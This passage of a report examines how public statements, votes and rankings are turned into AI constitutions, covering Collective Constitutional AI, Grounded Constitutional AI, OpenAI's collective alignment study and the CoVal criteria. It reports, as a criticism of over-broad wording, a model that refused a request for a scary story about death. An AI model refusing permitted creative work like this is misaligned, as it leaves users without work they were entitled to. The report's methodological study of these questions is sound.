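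Filtering out weak preferences has a similar risk. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" choices because "slightly better" choices were so unstable. That is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers. But applying the same rule to HelpSteer2 would discard many of the reasons about tone, including the flurk annotators' complaint about snark, because its guidelines reserved "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of taste.

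If most of the remaining reasons come from a few experienced people, that may not matter for a rubric about code, but it matters a great deal for a constitution that is supposed to reflect the public's views. The developer should count how many answers each check removes from each group, then ask people in the groups that lost the most answers to try again, perhaps by voice or in their first language. Giving extra weight to a group's remaining members takes less work, but it assumes that the people who wrote usable answers think like those who didn't.

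## Turning crowd statements into a constitution

After these checks, a developer may still have thousands of usable statements but room for only a few dozen principles. Someone has to decide which statements mean the same thing, which to keep and how to word them. These decisions can reduce or increase the influence of careless or flattering answers.

Three teams have described how they turned input from a crowd into a constitution. One had the public vote on statements, another used software to group similar statements, and the third worked backward from how people ranked a model's answers.

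### Voting on statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region. But it included only people who had recently both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this screen attracted more spam. The screen probably reduced non-attitudes too, but it excluded people who are affected by AI and don't follow the subject.

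Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people press "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements because people in pilots without them were confused and proposed off-topic rules. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. This requirement reduced nonsense and repetition, but it also meant that people read other rules before writing their own.

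Huang and colleagues think the starting statements probably didn't make a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation. But nine of the 75 principles in the finished constitution closely match starting statements, including those against endorsing torture and against being "threatening or aggressive". Participants might have proposed the same things anyway, and the researchers merged some participants' proposals into these nine, but about one principle in eight still began with the researchers. The researchers had tagged eight of their 21 starting statements as potentially controversial, and seven of those have no clear counterpart in the constitution.

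Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that a constitution can't enforce, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. Removing duplicates helps guard against stock phrases. If 50 people type "be honest", the phrase appears only once in the vote, and its success depends on how many people agree with it, not on how many typed it.

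The researchers then divided voters into two groups with different voting patterns and gave each statement $s$ a score:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $P$ is the estimated probability that a member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. Multiplying the groups' probabilities protects the smaller group. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other support a statement, it scores only 0.38. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

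Agreeing takes less thought than objecting, so some people may have agreed with nearly everything. Suppose a fifth of each group did. A statement that 80% of the careful voters support would get 84% in each group, raising its score from 0.64 to 0.71. But other statements would rise too, and because the cutoff depended on the number of ideas, mostly the same statements would be selected. Automatic agreement would distort the evidence of consensus more than the selection. Huang and colleagues report that opinions were rarely polarized, and this habit could explain part of that.

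Votes meant to look good are a bigger problem because they favor some statements over others. Few people want to vote against respect or fairness, even anonymously. Statements that are too vague to oppose also score well. The constitution includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". But two starting statements that forced a choice failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

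Three researchers merged similar statements by hand, turning ten about objectivity into four, for example. Merging matters because in Constitutional AI, the training method, a model typically compares two answers using one principle picked at random, so an idea that appears in three principles comes up three times as often. The finished list still has some repetition. One principle is to choose the response that is "as truthful as possible", and another is to choose the one that is as "close to the truth as possible".

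Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Another principle was "Choose the response that is least scary." Whoever wrote the original statement may only have meant that the AI shouldn't threaten people. But when the researchers asked the trained model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while a model trained on Anthropic's existing constitution wrote one. This is only one prompt, but it illustrates why a statement needs a reason attached. If the writer had explained what they were afraid of, the researchers could have worded the principle to allow scary stories.

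Another principle is that the model should ask for clarification when it doesn't understand. When a user said the weather was "really squirbly", the model replied that it didn't know the word and asked what the user meant. This reply was much like the preferred answer to the flurk message.

The two models differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. They scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and math, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored slightly higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons, though the results table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the lead. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The difference was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest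 the public's principle about accessibility may be the reason. That principle may have improved the model even if some people voted for it only to look good.

These results are good evidence that public statements can produce a usable constitution, but weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the principles.

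### Grouping statements by similarity

Bell and colleagues designed Grounded Constitutional AI to work without a vote so that it could handle input from millions of people. A language model first rewrites what people wrote as principles. They instructed the model to leave out specifics and capture the larger idea when it rewrote reasons from HelpSteer2.

Rewriting statements as principles can carry the form's wording into the constitution. The annotator who organized a justification under "Helpfulness" and "Clarity" was comparing two replies to someone who wanted a topic explained in depth. The model turned that justification into one principle about giving a detailed plan "to enhance helpfulness" and another about using structured information "to improve clarity". Rewriting can also hide the difference between careful and careless reasons, since "Asks for English, which seems dismissive"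 and "better tone" could both become "use a respectful tone".

For the PRISM statements, the model split each person's text into separate principles. One participant wanted AI to be friendly and uplifting, avoid "vile or unethical responses", remember past conversations and always be respectful. The published example lists three principles from this text and leaves out respect, perhaps because the model counted it as part of friendliness. Splitting also gives more influence to people who list many virtues, since naming six produces six candidate principles while describing one serious worry produces only one.

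The next step turns each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Software groups nearby principles, and a language model summarizes the five nearest the center of each group. An unusual remark at the edge of a large group is therefore likely to be left out of the summary.

Bell and colleagues scored the principles from HelpSteer2 by how well they predicted the annotators' choices:

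$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant pairs} + 9}$$

The 9 added to the denominator lowers the scores of rarely applied principles the most. A principle that applies to nine pairs and predicts all of them correctly scores 9/18, or 0.50. A vaguer principle that applies to 900 pairs and predicts 60% of them correctly ranks higher, with a score of 540/909, or 0.59.

Even so, this step is the method's best protection against reasons that annotators give to look good. If they wrote about respect but chose answers by length, a principle about respect should predict their choices badly. It could still predict them well if the longer answers also happened to be more respectful.

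The PRISM statements had no choices to predict, so Bell and colleagues ranked those groups by how tightly packed they were:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v_i - \bar{v} \rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of principles in the group, $v_i$ is the position of principle $i$ and $\bar{v}$ is the group's center. Bell and colleagues use a small spread as a proxy for consensus, so the groups with the smallest spread rank highest.

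### How stock phrases could come out on top

People who make little effort tend to write the same few phrases, while people who think about a question tend to answer it in their own words. Ranking groups by tightness could therefore favor low-effort answers. In this invented example, each person contributes one principle, and all the principles in a group are the same distance from its center.

| What the group wrote | People | Distance from center | Spread | Rank |
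|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful", with small variations | 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Admit uncertainty, with examples from medicine, law and cooking | 8 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Keep secrets, with examples involving spouses, employers and the police | 12 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 3 |

The groups are ranked by spread, from the most similar statements to the most varied. Spread is an average, so the number of people in a group doesn't affect its rank. The stock phrase about respect comes first although only four people wrote it, and it would supply the principle if the constitution had room for only one. Three times as many people raised privacy, but that group comes last because each person described a different situation.

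This is an inference from the formula, and Bell and colleagues don't report that it happened. Rewriting would bring the privacy statements closer together by removing their details, which would shrink the gap. The software's clustering method is meant to keep each sizable body of opinion represented among the groups, but the ranking can still eliminate those groups afterward. When two groups mean the same thing, the procedure keeps the tighter one, which again favors stock wording. Statements that several people pasted from the same chatbot would have the same advantage.

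Statements can also be close in wording while disagreeing. "AI should remember what I tell it" and "AI should forget what I tell it" are about the same subject in nearly the same words, so the software could put them in one group and count a disagreement as consensus.

A developer could check for these problems by adding ten versions of an empty statement, such as "AI should be good", to see whether it reaches the final list, and by counting how many different people contributed to each group. Bell and colleagues warn that their scores aren't valid expressions of support, and that the people affected should discuss and ratify any constitution the method produces.

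### What people preferred when they saw the whole list

Bell and colleagues compared their constitution with one from an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model infers principles from the choices alone. In the survey of 51 people, 41 preferred the new constitution for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States.

People who rated the principles one at a time didn't share this preference. Average personal agreement was 4.57 out of 5 for the older method's principles and 4.44 for the new one's, a difference that could be chance. The older method was also slightly ahead on the other eight questions. Bell and colleagues count only its lead on fairness as statistically significant, though by their published margins its lead on faithfulness, meaning resistance to distortion, just qualifies too. (Two of their tables disagree about which constitution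 six of the principles came from. The lead on fairness holds up under both versions, but the lead on personal agreement disappears under one of them.)

The new constitution also included the PRISM statements, so the 41 votes don't show that written reasons produce a better constitution than choices alone. The older method's list was narrow, and half of its ten principles were about providing detail, explanation or elaboration. In people's comments on their preferences, all 70 that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favored the new constitution. Those themes are much more common in PRISM than in HelpSteer2, so the PRISM statements may account for most of the lead. A fairer test of written reasons would use only HelpSteer2, comparing a constitution based on its reasons with one based on its choices.

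The same problem affects the comparison between the models trained on the two lists. They performed about equally on tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the researchers judged that 11% of the new-constitution model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the other model's. This difference suggests that the choice of principles matters, but not that asking annotators for reasons caused the improvement.

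### Working backward from rankings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, which the company used to revise its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Participants ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings, rather than commenting on the whole document. They also rated ready-made criteria and could write their own.

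OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec by having a language model rank the same answers according to that document. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure can't be credited entirely to the Model Spec, because the ranking model had already learned from data related to human preferences and might have agreed with people fairly often without the document. Running the same model without the Model Spec would show how much it contributed.

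In one of the two methods OpenAI used to turn the disagreements into proposed changes, a language model read the rankings and explanations, suggested changes, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. Empty explanations should do little harm here, because a useless change won't improve agreement. A change could still improve agreement for the wrong reason, for example by favoring longer answers.

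In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, as the automated method had not, that participants would want the AI to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a check that relies on explanations gives more influence to people who write good-sounding ones, whether or not those were their real reasons.

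OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting some on principle or because they weren't practical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, so a misreading at any stage could have reached the document.

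### From criteria to rubrics

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released the criteria from this study and tested whether they predicted people's preferences. For each prompt, participants first ranked the four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria.

Participants ranked first, so the ready-made criteria could not influence their choice. But they saw those criteria before writing their own, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored them. OpenAI's description suggests that participants explained their rankings before they saw the criteria. If so, researchers could look for concerns that are missing from the explanations but appear in the criteria participants wrote later, as with free text collected before and after showing a checklist.

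Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove entries such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this". They also removed unclear, irrelevant and contradictory entries, such as one participant's request that the model "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts, or 15.4 per prompt. If six of those were ready-made, participants wrote about nine. With about 17 people per prompt, that is roughly one usable criterion for every two people.

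In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 17 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2.03, or about 10.2. Participants could also write their own criteria, but they didn't see each other's, so each new criterion has only its writer's rating. If that rating is 10, the weight is also 10, nearly the same as for the criterion 17 people rated. This weighting preserves concerns that only one person noticed, which the agreement filter in *RLBFF* would remove. It also gives a lot of influence to anyone who writes a careless criterion and rates it 10.

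The short version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't repeat or contradict each other. This reduces the influence of odd or repetitive answers, but it can hide disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version is that the model should give Islamic context, and another is that it should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short version omits both.

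### Testing the criteria on new answers

For the test, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people and showed them new sets of answers to 140 of the prompts. Each set contained the crowd's original favorite, a version rewritten to satisfy the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. The researchers scored all three against the criteria and compared the scores with people's rankings.

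| Comparison | Full version | Short version | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choice between two answers in the new sets | Slightly over 60% | Slightly over 60% | 50% |
| The crowd's overall order for the new sets | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| The crowd's overall order for the original answers | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The 0.75 means the criteria put three out of four pairs in the same order as the crowd. This figure can be higher than the one for individuals because people disagree. If 60% of people prefer one answer, predicting that answer matches the crowd's preference but only 60% of individuals' preferences.

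Of the three projects, the one by Hitzig and colleagues most directly tests whether written criteria capture people's preferences. Huang and colleagues measured votes on statements and the behavior of a trained model, and Bell and colleagues asked people which list they liked. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to predict how people would rank sets of three answers, two of which were new. About 70% of those people had taken part in the original study, but the predictions were also right slightly over 60% of the time for the newcomers. If the criteria had been empty phrases, the predictions should have been close to chance.

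The test combined the ready-made criteria with the ones participants wrote, so the ready-made ones could be responsible for most of the result. Scoring the answers with each kind separately would settle this. The test was also probably easier than one on ordinary answers, because a model had rewritten one of the three answers to satisfy the criteria. The lower figures for the original answers suggest this, though Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets aren't directly comparable.

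A criterion can also predict choices without being the reason for them. If people prefer longer answers and ask for "thorough information", a criterion based on that request will predict their choices well even if they don't care what the extra information is. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score existing models, not to train a new one, so it is still unknown whether training on the criteria improves a model.

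### Whether a constitution should use people's public answers

A developer writing a constitution should perhaps collect the flattering answers that this report has so far counted as errors. The philosopher John Rawls argued that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone it governs, an idea Bell and colleagues used in designing their survey. Huang and colleagues cite a related argument by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on AI, that developers should look for principles people widely regard as fair rather than the one true moral theory.

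By this reasoning, what people will defend in front of others matters more than what they privately enjoy. Someone may like being flattered by a chatbot and still think chatbots in general shouldn't flatter people. If they write down only the second view, their statement is misleading data for a reward model trained to please them, but it is the right rule for a constitution. The same goes for someone who hides a prejudice, since most people wouldn't want it in the constitution.

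Bell and colleagues' survey weakly supports this. Of the 51 people, 7 mentioned fairness when explaining which constitution they preferred for themselves, and 13 did when explaining which one should govern AI for the whole country. Mentions of tone fell from 9 to 5. The numbers are small, but people seem to have applied a more public standard when choosing for the country.

I find this a reasonable defense of social desirability, but it doesn't extend to satisficing.

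An answer should count as endorsement of a rule only if the person still stands by it after seeing what the rule would make the AI do. A stock phrase typed to finish the survey, a paragraph written by a chatbot, and an automatic "agree" don't represent a considered public position.

The main objection is that agreeing on principles doesn't settle conflicts between them. The public constitution asks for responses that are as helpful as possible, most creative and least scary, which conflict when a user requests a horror story. Huang and colleagues say they didn't address such tradeoffs and left them to the model. When training picks principles at random, the outcome depends partly on how many principles favor each side, a number nobody voted on. The OpenAI study had a similar gap because participants judged each behavior in isolation. They could approve of erotica, for example, without considering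 children's safety.

Asking people to rank principles, or to divide a fixed number of points among them, would help with the most general conflicts. But someone who puts honesty above kindness may still want a gentle answer for a grieving user. Drafters therefore also need people's decisions on particular cases and the reasons for them. An explanation such as "Don't tell the story, because the user said she's nine" supports a much narrower rule than "least scary" does.

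### Longer documents and later attempts at public input

The companies now explain more fully in their own documents how a model should weigh competing aims. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for its model's values and behavior, and thank outside reviewers for their contributions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, describes the document as an extended explanation of why the model should behave in certain ways, whereas the earlier version was a shorter set of principles.

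In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a Model Spec reorganized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. But explaining values doesn't automatically settle hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult ones.

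An explanatory document could make better use of the public's reasons than a list, because it has room for exceptions and for the worry behind a rule. But it is harder to vote on, because judging a long argument about when honesty should give way to kindness takes much longer than agreeing or disagreeing with "be respectful". Tired participants would be tempted to approve the argument without reading it.

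Other forms of public input were under discussion in 2026. Anthropic began talking with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and civic leaders, and hopes these conversations might inform its constitution. Such people have often thought about the questions for years, so non-attitudes should be less of a problem, but they aren't a sample of the public. Lawfare raises the question of whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to change it.

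In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for community assemblies in international AI governance. Both focus more on how society governs AI than on the wording of one model's constitution, but assemblies could also suit the task of writing one. Assembly members have time to hear objections and change their minds, unlike people casting 30 quick votes on a website. But they also have to speak in front of each other, which may increase the pressure to look good. A secret ballot after the discussion would show whether people still support the principles they defended aloud.
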